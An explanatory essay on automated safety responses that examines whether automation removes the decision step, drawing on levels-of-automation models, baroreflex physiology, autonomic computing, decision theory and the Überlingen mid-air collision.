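# Automated safety responses and the decision step: what automation removes, what it moves, and whether the aim is coherent

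## The four stages of a safety response and the claim about the third

An automated safety response is an action a machine takes to prevent or limit harm without a person acting at that moment. Chemical plants shut themselves down, cars brake for pedestrians, and computer networks lock accounts that show signs of theft. Engineers usually divide such a response into four stages: collecting data, interpreting them, choosing what to do, and doing it. The third stage is contested. Designers sometimes call a response "autonomic", meaning regulated without conscious attention, as heart rate is, and claim that such a response eliminates the decision.

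A pressure vessel is a simple case for examining that claim. In this example, the vessel is a closed steel tank of gas that will burst if the pressure inside gets too high. A transmitter on the tank measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a limit, say 10 bar. If the pressure reaches the limit, the controller sends a signal that opens a valve, and gas escapes to a safe place. This takes about a second, and the operators in the control room may learn of it only when a lamp comes on.

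It is debatable what, if anything, in that chain decides to open the valve. It could be the controller, because the valve could have stayed shut and the comparison settled that it would open. It could also be the engineer who picked 10 bar, perhaps years earlier, because that number and the wiring determine what the controller does. Or someone might hold that nothing decided, just as nothing decides that a glass will break when it hits the floor. The answer matters when the valve opens or stays shut at the wrong time and people want to know whose choice that was.

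### Where the four stages come from

The four-stage division has an academic version and a military one, with different origins. The academic version comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine might take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The main criterion for judging a design is how it affects the performance of the people who work with it. The automation's reliability and the seriousness of its consequences are secondary criteria.

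The model has four stages, but the vessel has only three devices. The transmitter acquires the information and the valve implements the action, so the controller must handle both analysis and decision. It does so with a single comparison, which determines both whether the pressure is dangerous and whether the valve should open. The controller has no separate part for deciding, which is probably one reason the no-decision view is tempting. If the plant had a second remedy, such as cutting the heater, the two stages would be separate, because the controller would still have to choose a remedy after finding that the pressure was too high.

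The military version comes from network security. *Active Cyber Defense*, an April 2014 paper by Herring and Willett of the US National Security Agency, sets out a plan for defending the Defense Department's networks at the speed of the attacks on them. It divides the work into sensing, sense-making, decision-making and acting, and adds two supporting functions, one for messages between tools and one for managing the whole. Its diagram labels the four main stages observe, orient, decide and act. These are the steps of the OODA loop, a description of how a combatant keeps responding to a changing situation, which people usually credit to the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. *Active Cyber Defense* does not cite the 2000 paper. Two groups with different purposes divided the process in nearly the same places, which is some evidence that the divisions are useful, though it doesn't show that every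 working system contains four separate parts.

Herring and Willett define decision-making as selecting "the best choice(s) among available options". This definition doesn't settle whether the pressure vessel's controller makes a decision. The controller has two options, open and shut, but it doesn't rank them, and people disagree about whether "selecting the best" requires a ranking. The same difficulty arises with SHARKSEER, the one working system that the paper describes, a set of commercial products that inspects traffic at the edge of a network. Its sense-making stage is elaborate, with separate analytics for known malware, the behaviour of suspicious files and the behaviour of human intruders. The paper reports little about its decision-making except that alerts "stimulate simple courses of action", and the acting stage can only block a packet or let it pass. SHARKSEER therefore has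 the same structure as the pressure vessel, with much more sophisticated sensing.

Herring and Willett also note in passing that decisions occur throughout the workflow and outside it, although only one stage is named for them. Their account of sensor setup supports this. An administrator starts from the rules that a decision-maker must follow, works out which facts would show compliance, and then places sensors to collect those facts, at a frequency that depends on how soon each fact becomes too old to use. In doing so, the administrator has already decided what the system can detect. In a later set of slides, *Adaptive Knowledge Encoding for Agile Cybersecurity Operations*, Willett divides the response to an intrusion into phases such as detection, triage, isolation and recovery. He calculates the total response time by adding up the phases and nine separate observe-orient-decide-act loops,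 so by his count a single incident involves at least nine decisions.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a sharper example from aviation. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors may detect it at once, but the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to, for example, 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after it reached the speed at which the crew is committed to taking off. Inagaki classifies this as information acquisition, because the system is filtering what reaches the pilots. But the filter reflects a judgement that pilots do better without the bell at that moment. He also cites a distinction, from research on how experts make decisions in the field, between situation-diagnostic decisions, about what is going on, and action-selection decisions, about what to do. If diagnosis is a kind of decision, a system could make a decision at the second stage without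 making any real one at the third.

### Why cyber defenders wanted people out of the stages

Herring and Willett kept a role for people in their design. Their rule was that actions should be "automatable and not inherently automatic". They compared this to an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot may use or not. An operator who is comfortable with automating certain actions turns a switch on, and the system runs from sensing to acting without further help. With the switch off, the system queues its recommended actions for the operator to review, approve and execute. The owner of the equipment keeps the final say over any action. Even with the switch on, a person has made a decision, but it covers a class of future actions and comes before any particular alert.

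A successor programme, Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense, pushed harder for automation. The US Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency started it in 2014 with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *Toward a Capability-Based Architecture for Cyberspace Defense*, by Done, Willett and colleagues, gave the programme's reasons. Responses were too slow, largely because existing tools needed a person in the loop at several points in all four stages. Analysts had too little time to look at every alert, so many went unexamined and intruders got deeper into the network before anyone noticed. Attackers had also automated faster than defenders, and a labour-intensive defence could not grow to match the load. The programme's stated objective was to cut response time "from months to milliseconds".

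That objective combines two separate problems. Going from a month to a minute is a speed-up of about 43,000 times, which is similar in scale to the 60,000 times between a minute and a millisecond. A person can still approve each response if the defender has minutes to respond, since Herring and Willett put the pace of a contest with live operators at seconds to minutes, but not if the defender has only milliseconds. In the Verizon breach report that Herring and Willett cite, the months are the time that network owners took to discover an intrusion, which is mostly a failure of sensing and sense-making. Better detection would remove much of that delay without changing anyone's role in choosing the response, so the case for taking people out of the third stage has to rest on attacks that finish in seconds or on the large number of alerts.

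The programme's own proposal was more moderate than its slogan. Done and colleagues wanted to move people from "in-the-loop", where the response waits for them, to "on-the-loop", where they supervise and can step in. Their decision-making component recommends a response based on the organisation's policies and the likely damage on either side, with human review "as necessary". People write the preplanned responses in advance, test them in a safe environment and set policies that limit what the automation may do. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *IACD Baseline Architecture* (2017), a one-page diagram of the later design, still has a box for a "Decision-Making Engine", which determines which course of action is appropriate. So the engineers with the strongest practical reason to get people out of the stages kept a decision stage and automated it. A label on a diagram can't prove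 that the engine decides, but these designs don't support the no-decision claim.

### Ten levels of automation

How much of a response a machine carries out is a matter of degree, and the best-known scale for it is older than the four stages. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, where an operator at the surface shares the work of searching and handling objects with a computer. Inagaki gives Sheridan's simplified version of 1992, which runs as follows:

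1. The person does everything and the computer offers no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, and then always informs the person.
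8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most for safety responses, and they can be compared on the same vessel, with the transmitter, limit and valve unchanged. At level 5, when the pressure reaches 10 bar, the controller displays a request to open the valve and waits for an operator to press a button. At level 6, it announces that the valve will open in thirty seconds unless somebody presses "cancel". At level 7, the valve opens and the lamp comes on.

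Suppose the operator is on the telephone and doesn't look at the panel. At level 5 the valve stays shut and the tank may burst, which is a missed hazard. At level 6 the valve opens, and if the reading was wrong, the plant has lost some gas to a false trip, a response when there was no hazard. The operator has the same information and the same power to decide at both levels, but the result of doing nothing is different. A person explicitly approved every opening at level 5, whereas the record of an opening at level 6 looks the same whether the operator considered the situation and agreed or never looked at the panel. A designer who adds a veto to keep human deliberation in the process may get very little of it.

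The thirty-second veto window also uses up part of the available time, the interval between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which a response still works. If the pressure is climbing fast, the designer has to shorten the window, and as it approaches zero, level 6 becomes level 7. At level 7 the operator has no part in that opening of the valve but may be able to close it afterwards.

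Herring and Willett's switch also fits on the scale, though they describe nothing at level 6. With the switch on, the system works at about level 7, because its messaging function keeps people aware of what it has done. With the switch off, it drops to level 4, because the operator both approves and executes the action.

The scale's wording bears on the question about the vessel. Every level from 1 to 10 includes a decision, which shifts from the person to the machine as the levels rise, and at levels 9 and 10 the computer "decides". This may only be loose usage by engineers who were focused on other things. Still, someone who says that full automation eliminates the decision is describing it differently from the standard scale.

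### Stage and level are separate

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that each of the four stages can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and that one system can be automated to different degrees at different stages. A single number therefore can't describe how automated a system is. Three ways of building the vessel's protection illustrate this.

| Stage | Automatic trip | Trip with approval | Gauge and button |
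|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Transmitter reads the pressure | Transmitter reads the pressure | Operator reads a dial |
| Sense-making | Controller compares the reading with 10 bar | Controller compares the reading with 10 bar | Operator judges whether the pressure is too high |
| Decision | Controller settles it (level 7) | Operator approves or refuses (level 5) | Operator chooses unaided (level 1) |
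| Action | Powered valve opens on the controller's signal | Powered valve opens after approval | Powered valve opens when the operator presses a button |

The automatic trip and the trip with approval use the same sensing, sense-making and powered valve, and differ only at the decision step. The gauge-and-button design automates only the muscle work.

Real systems are just as uneven. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, tracks other aircraft, predicts a collision and picks the escape manoeuvre by itself, then tells the pilots to climb or descend. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki therefore puts the system's choice of manoeuvre at level 4. He also puts its action at level 4, because it cannot move the controls. Inagaki thinks more automation at the action stage could have prevented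 a crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a warning of high ground and applied full thrust, but they did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier to descend. If a mechanism had retracted it automatically, the pilots would still have decided to climb, and the machine would only have completed the action.

The ten levels fit the decision stage better than the others. A controller can suggest opening a valve, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a transmitter to suggest a pressure and await approval. Inagaki's use of level 4 for the action of a system that cannot act shows the same poor fit. For sensing, sense-making and action, the range from manual to automatic that Parasuraman and colleagues used is probably enough. The numbered levels are worth keeping for the decision stage, where it matters whether the machine waits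 for approval, allows time for a veto, or acts without waiting.

Distinguishing stage from level also splits the claim about "autonomic" responses into two separate questions. The first is whether the decision disappears when a designer raises the third stage to level 7 or beyond, or whether something or someone still makes it at another time or place. The second is whether, in either case, it makes sense to aim for a safety response in which no human deliberates.

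## What "autonomic" means in bodies and in machines

The claim that an autonomic response involves no decision seems plausible largely because the body regulates functions such as heart rate without conscious choice. How far this supports the claim depends on what the nervous system does in such cases. Blood pressure is a good case to examine because physiologists have traced most of the pathway from sensor to muscle.

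### How the body controls blood pressure

When a person stands up, blood shifts towards the legs and the pressure in the arteries of the neck drops. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, describes the correction as a loop with four parts: the controlled variable, a sensor, a comparator and effectors, the organs that change the variable. The sensors are stretch receptors in the walls of the aorta and the neck arteries, which fire faster when pressure rises and slower when it falls. Two nerves carry their signals to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, which adjusts the activity of two other sets of nerves. The parasympathetic nerves slow the heart, while the sympathetic nerves speed it up, strengthen each beat and narrow the blood vessels. When the person stands, the receptors fire less, so parasympathetic activity falls, sympathetic activity rises and the pressure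 recovers.

The loop can act on three quantities, because

blood pressure = volume pumped per beat × beats per minute × resistance of the vessels.

Suppose standing up cuts the volume of blood pumped per beat by 20 per cent. Without the person's attention, the body could restore the original pressure by raising heart rate 10 per cent and resistance in the blood vessels about 14 per cent, since 0.8 × 1.1 × 1.14 is roughly 1. In people at rest, the heart makes the entire initial correction. After six to eight seconds, the vessels account for most of the correction, according to Dampney (2017), in *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors*.

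Billman likens the brainstem cluster to a thermostat and calls it a "barostat". Zanutto, Valentinuzzi and Segura (2010) argue in *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure* that the cluster actually compares the receptors' signals with a set point that arrives from higher in the brain. If so, among other things, destroying the cluster should abolish the regulation, and cutting it off from the higher brain should leave the loop working. Earlier experiments fit both predictions. Rats with damage to the cluster on both sides lost the reflex, their blood pressure rose sharply and they died within hours, whereas removing the higher brain changed the reflexes little.

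Other physiologists are wary of this language. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* describes barostats and their relatives as "metaphorical constructs", and *Self-Organization of Blood Pressure Regulation* objects that a set point is supposed to be fixed, while this one would have to change constantly. The objection has some force. An engineer can point to the place where the pressure vessel's controller stores the figure of 10 bar, and nobody can point to a stored number in the brainstem. But the reflex does respond differently to different pressures, and physiologists can measure how. Dampney gives the standard curve:

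Y = A₄ + A₁ / (1 + exp[A₂(X − A₃)])

Here X is the average arterial pressure and Y is the activity of the sympathetic nerves. A₄ is the lowest activity, A₁ is the difference between the lowest and highest activity, A₂ sets the steepness of the curve, and A₃ is the pressure at the midpoint, where the reflex is most sensitive. Far above or below A₃, the curve flattens and further changes in pressure have almost no effect on nerve activity. "Set point" here is shorthand for the curve's position.

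### How exercise moves the set point

During exercise, blood pressure and heart rate rise together, which the reflex ought to prevent. The reflex still works, but its response curve shifts to higher pressures. Until about 1980, most physiologists concluded instead that exercise switched the reflex off or overrode it. Researchers tested this by fitting volunteers with a collar that applies pressure or suction to the neck, which changes the stretch on the receptors there, and recording how blood pressure responded at rest and during exercise. The curve shifted, but the reflex's maximum sensitivity did not change. *Neural Regulation of Cardiovascular Response to Exercise* describes a similar result from Melcher and Donald's experiment with dogs on a treadmill. During sleep, the curve shifts to lower pressures.

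To illustrate the shift with invented numbers, suppose nerve activity ranges from 20 to 100, with a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint of 95 mmHg at rest. A pressure of 115 mmHg gives an activity of about 30, so the vessels relax and the pressure falls. If exercise moves the midpoint to 115, the same pressure gives an activity of 60, which is what 95 gave at rest, and the reflex holds the pressure there. This is like raising the pressure vessel's limit from 10 bar to 12 whenever the plant enters a different operating mode.

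The brain does a good part of this resetting. In one human study that Dampney reviews, experimenters vibrated the tendon of a working muscle, which reduced the command the brain had to send for the same contraction, or the tendon of the opposing muscle, which increased it. Signals descending from the brain's motor cortex accounted for about half of the shift. Receptors in the working muscles also contribute. Billman adds that merely picturing the race before the start raises an athlete's heart rate and blood pressure. The athlete's choice to run moved the operating range of a reflex that the athlete wasn't thinking about.

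Billman puts the autonomic nervous system in the middle of a hierarchy and compares it to an airliner's autopilot. The autopilot holds the heading the pilot has set, air traffic controllers direct the pilot, and a regulator writes the rules for the controllers.

### The withdrawal reflex

The familiar reflex of pulling a hand off a hot stove isn't strictly autonomic, because it uses muscles that people can also move at will. The autonomic nervous system serves the heart, blood vessels, glands and gut. *Spinal Reflexes*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, describes the leg's version of the reflex. When someone steps on something sharp, pain receptors in the foot send a signal to the spinal cord. Some intermediate nerve cells there activate the muscles that bend the leg, while others inhibit the muscles that straighten it. A parallel set crosses to the other side of the cord and stiffens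 the other leg so the person doesn't fall. None of this needs the brain, and the fastest reflexes take about a hundredth of a second.

A person can sometimes hold back the movement. *The influence of high-level beliefs on self-regulatory engagement* contrasts the stove with a hot plate of food, which a hungry person may keep holding despite the pain. The experimenters applied heat to the inside of volunteers' wrists and, on some trials, required them not to pull away. In half the trials, the volunteers could choose to endure the heat or end the trial at once. The task tests self-control because the urge to withdraw doesn't fade while the heat lasts.

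Holding back a reflex takes effort, and distraction isn't enough. *Pupil dilation evoked by painful electrical stimulation is abolished during pain inhibition* reports that volunteers who did mental arithmetic during painful electric shocks felt less pain, but their withdrawal reflex was as large as before. This is fairly direct evidence that the reflex runs without attention.

The withdrawal reflex is also more sophisticated than its reputation suggests. *Identification of a novel spinal nociceptive-motor gate control for Aδ pain stimuli* describes rats in which an inhibitory mechanism briefly delayed paw withdrawal until the animal's stance could support the movement. Something in the rat's nervous system determined whether the paw moved immediately or a moment later, and we don't need to suppose that the rat thought about it.

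Specialists disagree about how much of this should be called "reflex". In *What do reflex and voluntary mean?* (Prochazka and colleagues, 2000), five physiologists tried to agree on a definition and produced five different analyses. One camp equates voluntary behaviour with consciousness and the ability to suppress the behaviour. The other treats all behaviour as interaction between sensing and movement, with "voluntary" as a label for the complicated cases. The physiologists did report that few if any responses are invariant. Even the knee-jerk, which nobody can suppress by concentrating according to the Oregon chapter, varies in strength with what the person is preparing to do, and training can change it over time. Anyone who uses reflexes as the model of a fixed response that involves no choice is relying on a view that physiologists gave up some time ago.

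### IBM's autonomic computing

Computing adopted the word "autonomic" in March 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, used it in a speech to describe computer systems that would look after themselves. IBM worried that large systems were becoming too complicated for even skilled people to install, tune and repair. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) says that Horn chose a biological term deliberately. The autonomic nervous system frees the conscious brain from many low-level but vital jobs, and the new systems were meant to do the same for administrators.

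Their design pairs an ordinary component, such as a database or a printer, with an "autonomic manager". The manager runs a loop:

1. It monitors the component and its surroundings.
2. It analyses what it has collected.
3. It plans a course of action.
4. It executes the plan.

All four steps draw on shared knowledge, which might include how the system is configured and what its administrators want. The steps match the four stages of a safety response almost one for one, with planning in place of the decision. Kephart and Chess expected people to keep making decisions, but less often and about more general things. Early systems would collect information for administrators, later ones would suggest actions, and eventually people would trust systems with "making—and acting on—lower-level decisions".

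People supply the goals and constraints. Kephart and Chess allow for behaviour fixed by a programmer at the lower levels, but at higher levels they want to replace it with objectives such as "maximize this utility function", leaving the system to work out the details as it runs. They warn that such a system would reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any mistake in stating the goals, and that an attacker who altered the goals would gain far more than by breaking into one machine.

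One of their examples shows how different the parts of such a system can be. An accounting system installs an upgrade made up of five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic program then studies the log files and the dependencies between the modules, infers which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer, who repairs it. Autonomic computing thus includes both a response that a programmer could have fixed in advance (if the tests fail, revert) and an inference about a fault that nobody had listed.

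### Two meanings of one word

"Autonomic" therefore has two meanings in engineering. One is a fixed response to a condition the system recognises, like the vessel's valve or the return to the old version. The other is a system that manages itself towards a goal and works out how to reach it.

Blood pressure control differs from the second kind because its responses can be specified in advance, even though it also keeps a variable near a target and Billman calls it goal-seeking. Given a person's state, whether resting, running or asleep, a physiologist can draw a curve that shows the response to every pressure before it occurs. An administrator can write down the objective for Kephart and Chess's manager but not its actions, because the manager constructs those when the situation arises. We can therefore test whether a process resembles a reflex by asking whether someone could have listed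 its response to each condition beforehand. If they could have written down only the goal, the process and the reflex share little more than the name "autonomic".

The same test helps distinguish "autonomic" from "automatic" and "autonomous". "Automatic" is the broadest term, since it means only that a machine acts without a person acting at that moment. A washing machine that starts to spin when its timer runs out is automatic, though it regulates nothing. "Autonomous" applies to a system that can choose its own course where nobody has specified a response. Goal-directed autonomic computing at least approaches this, and Kephart and Chess describe its components as software agents, with autonomy as a distinguishing feature. In physiology, Billman glosses "autonomic" as "autonomous and automatic", but by "autonomous" he means that the reflex runs without instructions from higher levels. A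 reflex can be autonomous in that sense and still be unable to deal with a new situation.

### "Autonomic security"

Computer security has inherited both meanings. A practitioner's blog post, *Autonomic Security* (2026), tries to separate them. It defines autonomic security as responses that execute on policy, with no human decision "at the moment they fire", where both the responses are well defined and the conditions well understood. Autonomous security is AI making judgement calls in new situations. The post's main examples fit or nearly fit its definition of autonomic security. Antivirus programs have quarantined files without asking since 1987, and intrusion prevention systems have dropped suspicious traffic since the mid-2000s.

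The post's worked example fits its definition of "autonomic" less well. After an alert about repeated password attempts from an internet address, Claude, Anthropic's language model, is told to search the logs for legitimate traffic from that address in the past 24 hours. If it finds none, it blocks the address and records its reasoning; otherwise, it passes the case to an analyst. The two branches are fixed, but the instructions don't define legitimate traffic. A successful login might come from an employee or from an attacker who guessed the password. The model has to decide from context, and the post says that the agent "makes a judgment". If the instructions had defined legitimate traffic as, say, any login confirmed by a second factor, the response would have been autonomic by the post's definition, and a short script could have carried it out without a language model.

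One blog post is only evidence of how people use the word, but Google also uses it for a detailed plan. In *Autonomic Security Operations*, Ghanizada and Chuvakin describe how to remake the teams that watch a company's networks for attacks. They define this as "a combination of philosophies, practices, and tools" that makes an organisation better at withstanding attacks through an adaptive and highly automated approach. This meaning is looser than the other two because it covers the work of a whole department, including how it hires people and shares what it learns. Their model is Google's site reliability engineers, who spend half their time running systems and the other half automating that work.

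They also want to keep people in the process. They expect that human experts, working at human speed, will still be needed to find out what happened in intrusions by the most capable attackers. Google Cloud's post announcing the paper states more bluntly that "autonomic" does not mean "without people" or "fully automated", which its author calls "quite impossible". So the most prominent use of the term in security doesn't really address, let alone support, the idea that an autonomic response eliminates the decision.

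Google has since changed its terms. Google Cloud's product page *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* advertises AI agents that investigate alerts and hunt for threats "autonomously". Witts (2026), in *Google Cloud*, reports that the company's Jon Ramsey expects people to come to support the agents, stepping in only when the system meets something it has never seen before. The blog post drew the same line between familiar and new situations. Whether a system can recognise that a situation is new is a separate and difficult problem.

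### What the bodily precedent can support

People who use the analogy usually want more from it than a definition. The blog post expresses hope for a security programme that behaves "like an immune system: fast, proportionate, and mostly invisible". The reasoning seems to be that unattended responses can be safe because bodies have relied on them for a very long time.

Immune systems are an awkward example for this argument. In allergic shock, the immune system reacts to something harmless, such as a peanut, which engineers would call a false trip. All the damage comes from the reaction itself, which widens blood vessels throughout the body until blood pressure collapses, and can kill within minutes.

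The blood pressure reflex fails in the opposite way, by missing a hazard. Zanutto and colleagues note that in people with chronically high blood pressure, the reflex's curve moves to the raised pressure and the reflex operates around that. The shift can begin quickly. They describe an experiment in which Kunze held the pressure in an isolated neck artery at 80, 120 or 160 mmHg for twenty minutes, and the threshold for the reflex settled at about 78, 113 and 126 mmHg. The reflex may not have caused the patient's high blood pressure, but it now steadies the pressure at a harmful level instead of bringing it down. This failure comes from the same adjustability that is useful during exercise. A network monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic could fail in the same way if an intruder raised the traffic slowly enough.

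Natural selection can preserve a mechanism despite such failures, even fatal ones, if its bearers still leave more descendants on average. The designer of an industrial plant or a network needs to know how often a particular response will fire wrongly or fail to fire in that system, and evolutionary history has no bearing on those rates.

The blood pressure reflex also makes small corrections, beat by beat, and each one changes the pressure that the receptors measure next, so the reflex soon corrects any overshoot. A locked account or an emergency shutdown is a single large step, and nothing in the response itself undoes it if it was a mistake. The withdrawal reflex is closer to these, but lifting a foot needlessly does almost no harm. The precedent from the body probably supports some unattended responses, namely those that correct themselves continuously or do little harm when they are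 wrong, but it gives much less support to an automatic shutdown of a hospital's network.

These bodily processes involve neither attention nor reasons. The withdrawal reflex was just as strong in people busy with arithmetic, and the brainstem doesn't weigh reasons for speeding up the heart against reasons for slowing it down. The processes do involve something like comparison, since the response depends on where the pressure lies on a movable curve. They also involve selection, because the heart speeds up when it could have slowed down, and the rat's paw stays on the ground until the other three can take the weight. Physiological evidence can't settle whether selection without reasons is a decision, because that depends on what "decision" means.

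## What counts as a decision

People use the word "decision" for at least three things: choosing one response over another, weighing reasons beforehand, and approving a response with the authority to do so. Automation still involves choosing a response, but it usually removes the weighing of reasons from the moment of action, and it may also remove the approval.

### Selection, deliberation and authorisation

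*Selection* is the settling of one response rather than another, by whatever process. A system selects if it has at least two possible responses and the situation determines which one it makes. Mathematically, selection is a function from situations to responses that takes more than one value. For the pressure vessel with its limit of 10 bar, where p is the measured pressure, the function is:

f(p) = open, if p ≥ 10 bar

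f(p) = shut, if p < 10 bar

If someone welded the valve open, the function would have the same value at every pressure, and the vessel would no longer select anything.

This definition needs to count something as a response only if a designer or natural selection has shaped the system to do it in some situations and not in others. Otherwise it would also cover a glass that breaks when it falls a metre and survives a fall of a centimetre, though nobody made the glass to break at one height and not the other. Some pressure vessels have a rupture disc instead of a powered valve, a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure and lets the gas out. Physically the disc resembles the glass more than the controller, but it does select, because an engineer chose its thickness so that it would burst at 10 bar and hold at 9.

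*Deliberation* is weighing reasons for and against the options before choosing one. An operator might reason that opening the valve would save the tank but waste a day's production. The controller only compares two numbers, neither of which represents the lost production. The engineer who chose the 10 bar threshold may have weighed that loss years earlier, so we need to specify whether we are asking if anyone ever deliberated or if anyone did when the valve opened.

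*Authorisation* happens when a question is settled by someone who has the right to settle it and is accountable for doing so. An intruder who opens the valve by hand has selected an action and may have deliberated about it, but has not authorised it. An authorisation can cover a single action or a whole class of actions, and can be given long before any of them is taken.

Suppose a plant replaces an operator at a button with an automatic trip. Selection continues, because the valve still opens in some situations and stays shut in others. Deliberation at the moment of action ends, because nobody weighs anything between the reading and the opening. The equipment does not show whether anyone authorised the opening. At one plant, a safety engineer may have calculated a limit of 10 bar and a manager signed for it. At another, 10 bar may be the controller's factory setting, which nobody checked.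 The two valves would behave identically, but only the first plant authorised its valve to open.

The cyber defence plan of Herring and Willett also separates selection from authorisation, though it uses "decision" for both. In one of their scenarios, the sensors are in Hawaii, the sense-making is in Washington, the decision-making is at US Cyber Command, and the action is in the European Command. The decision-making function selects a response, but the owner of the equipment keeps the final say and authorises it. Selecting responses faster wouldn't solve a problem that Herring and Willett acknowledge is unsolved, which is how to establish in real time whose requirement prevails when national policy conflicts with local operational needs.

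### What more can be said of a thermostat

A thermostat selects, since it turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether it does anything more. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, claimed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a thermostat can have three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and the goal that the room should be all right. He accepted that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat. He argued that such descriptions are easiest to apply to machines we understand, but more useful when we don't know how a machine works.

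Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The thermostat barely passes this test. Its supposed belief isn't specifically about a room, because the same device could regulate a tank of water without any change inside it. If we gave it more ways to sense and act on the room, its internal states would fit fewer and fewer other things. Dennett saw no point in this process at which real belief begins. John Searle disagreed with this approach. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he treated it as a basic fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise must be wrong.

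The dispute between Searle and McCarthy over whether thermostats have beliefs has limited bearing on safety responses. Searle can accept that a thermostat turns the heating on in some conditions and not in others, which is all that selection requires. Even in McCarthy's description, the thermostat has one belief at a time and each belief leads to one action, so it has no competing reasons to weigh.

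Some engineers use a stricter definition that falls between selection and deliberation. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, calls a system "autonomous-decisive" if it rationally takes decisions based on the content of its beliefs, where "rationally" means choosing actions that it believes promise success. In one example, a self-driving car has to determine whether to turn right or let another car pass first. It aims to save time but, more importantly, to avoid collisions. Its sensors are limited, so several versions of the world seem possible, each with its own past, present and predicted future.

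A thermostat that reads 15 degrees can't represent the possibility that the reading is wrong. Rakow's car can represent alternatives, and it has one goal that favours turning now and another that may count against it. Whether that amounts to weighing reasons is debatable, but it is much closer to deliberation than anything the pressure vessel does. The claim that automation removes deliberation from the moment of action is therefore easiest to defend for responses that someone fixed in advance.

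### Experts who decide without comparing options

If a decision required deliberation, many of the most skilled human decisions wouldn't count. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and examined 156 points at which a commander had to settle what to do. In over 80 per cent of them, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the typical action for it. They found evidence that the commander compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent.

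Gary Klein called this pattern "recognition-primed decision". In *Sources of Power* (1998), he recalls a commander who said he never made decisions. The researchers still counted the commander's choices as decisions because other reasonable courses of action were available, whether or not he had considered them. In effect, the commander used "decision" to mean deliberation, while the researchers used it to mean selection.

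Some of these cases do involve deliberation. In one rescue Klein describes, a woman had fallen from an overpass onto the metal supports of a road sign. The officer in charge imagined lifting her with one kind of harness, foresaw a problem and rejected it. He did the same with another, then settled on a ladder belt because he could imagine it working. He considered reasons against particular options but never ranked the options against one another. This is still deliberation as defined above, though it takes less work than the kind most textbooks on decision-making recommend.

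The commander who acts at once on recognition is harder to distinguish from the pressure vessel. Both go from a recognised condition to a standard response. One difference is that recognition gives the commander expectations about what should happen next. Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire didn't die down as it should have, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. A controller with a single limit only compares each reading with that limit. An engineer could add a check for anomalies, such as rejecting a pressure reading that jumps faster than gas can flow, but it would cover only the anomalies the engineer had thought of.

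The other difference is authorisation. The fire service put the commander in charge, and the commander has to answer for the result. This is probably a large part of why people readily say the commander decided but hesitate to say the same of the valve, even when neither compared any options.

### The Überlingen collision

TCAS separates selection from action more sharply than either of these cases, because it selects an escape manoeuvre and the airliner's pilots fly it. If two aircraft on a collision course both have it, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, although both had working TCAS equipment. Everyone on board the two aircraft died.

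The following timeline comes from the accident investigation by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation, published as the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
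| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb"; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

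The controller was working alone at two workstations. The usual telephone lines were shut down for much of the time, and he didn't have the visual alert that would normally have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. He noticed it too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. Even so, the BFU concluded that his instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. TCAS had also issued a workable pair of manoeuvres. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both descended.

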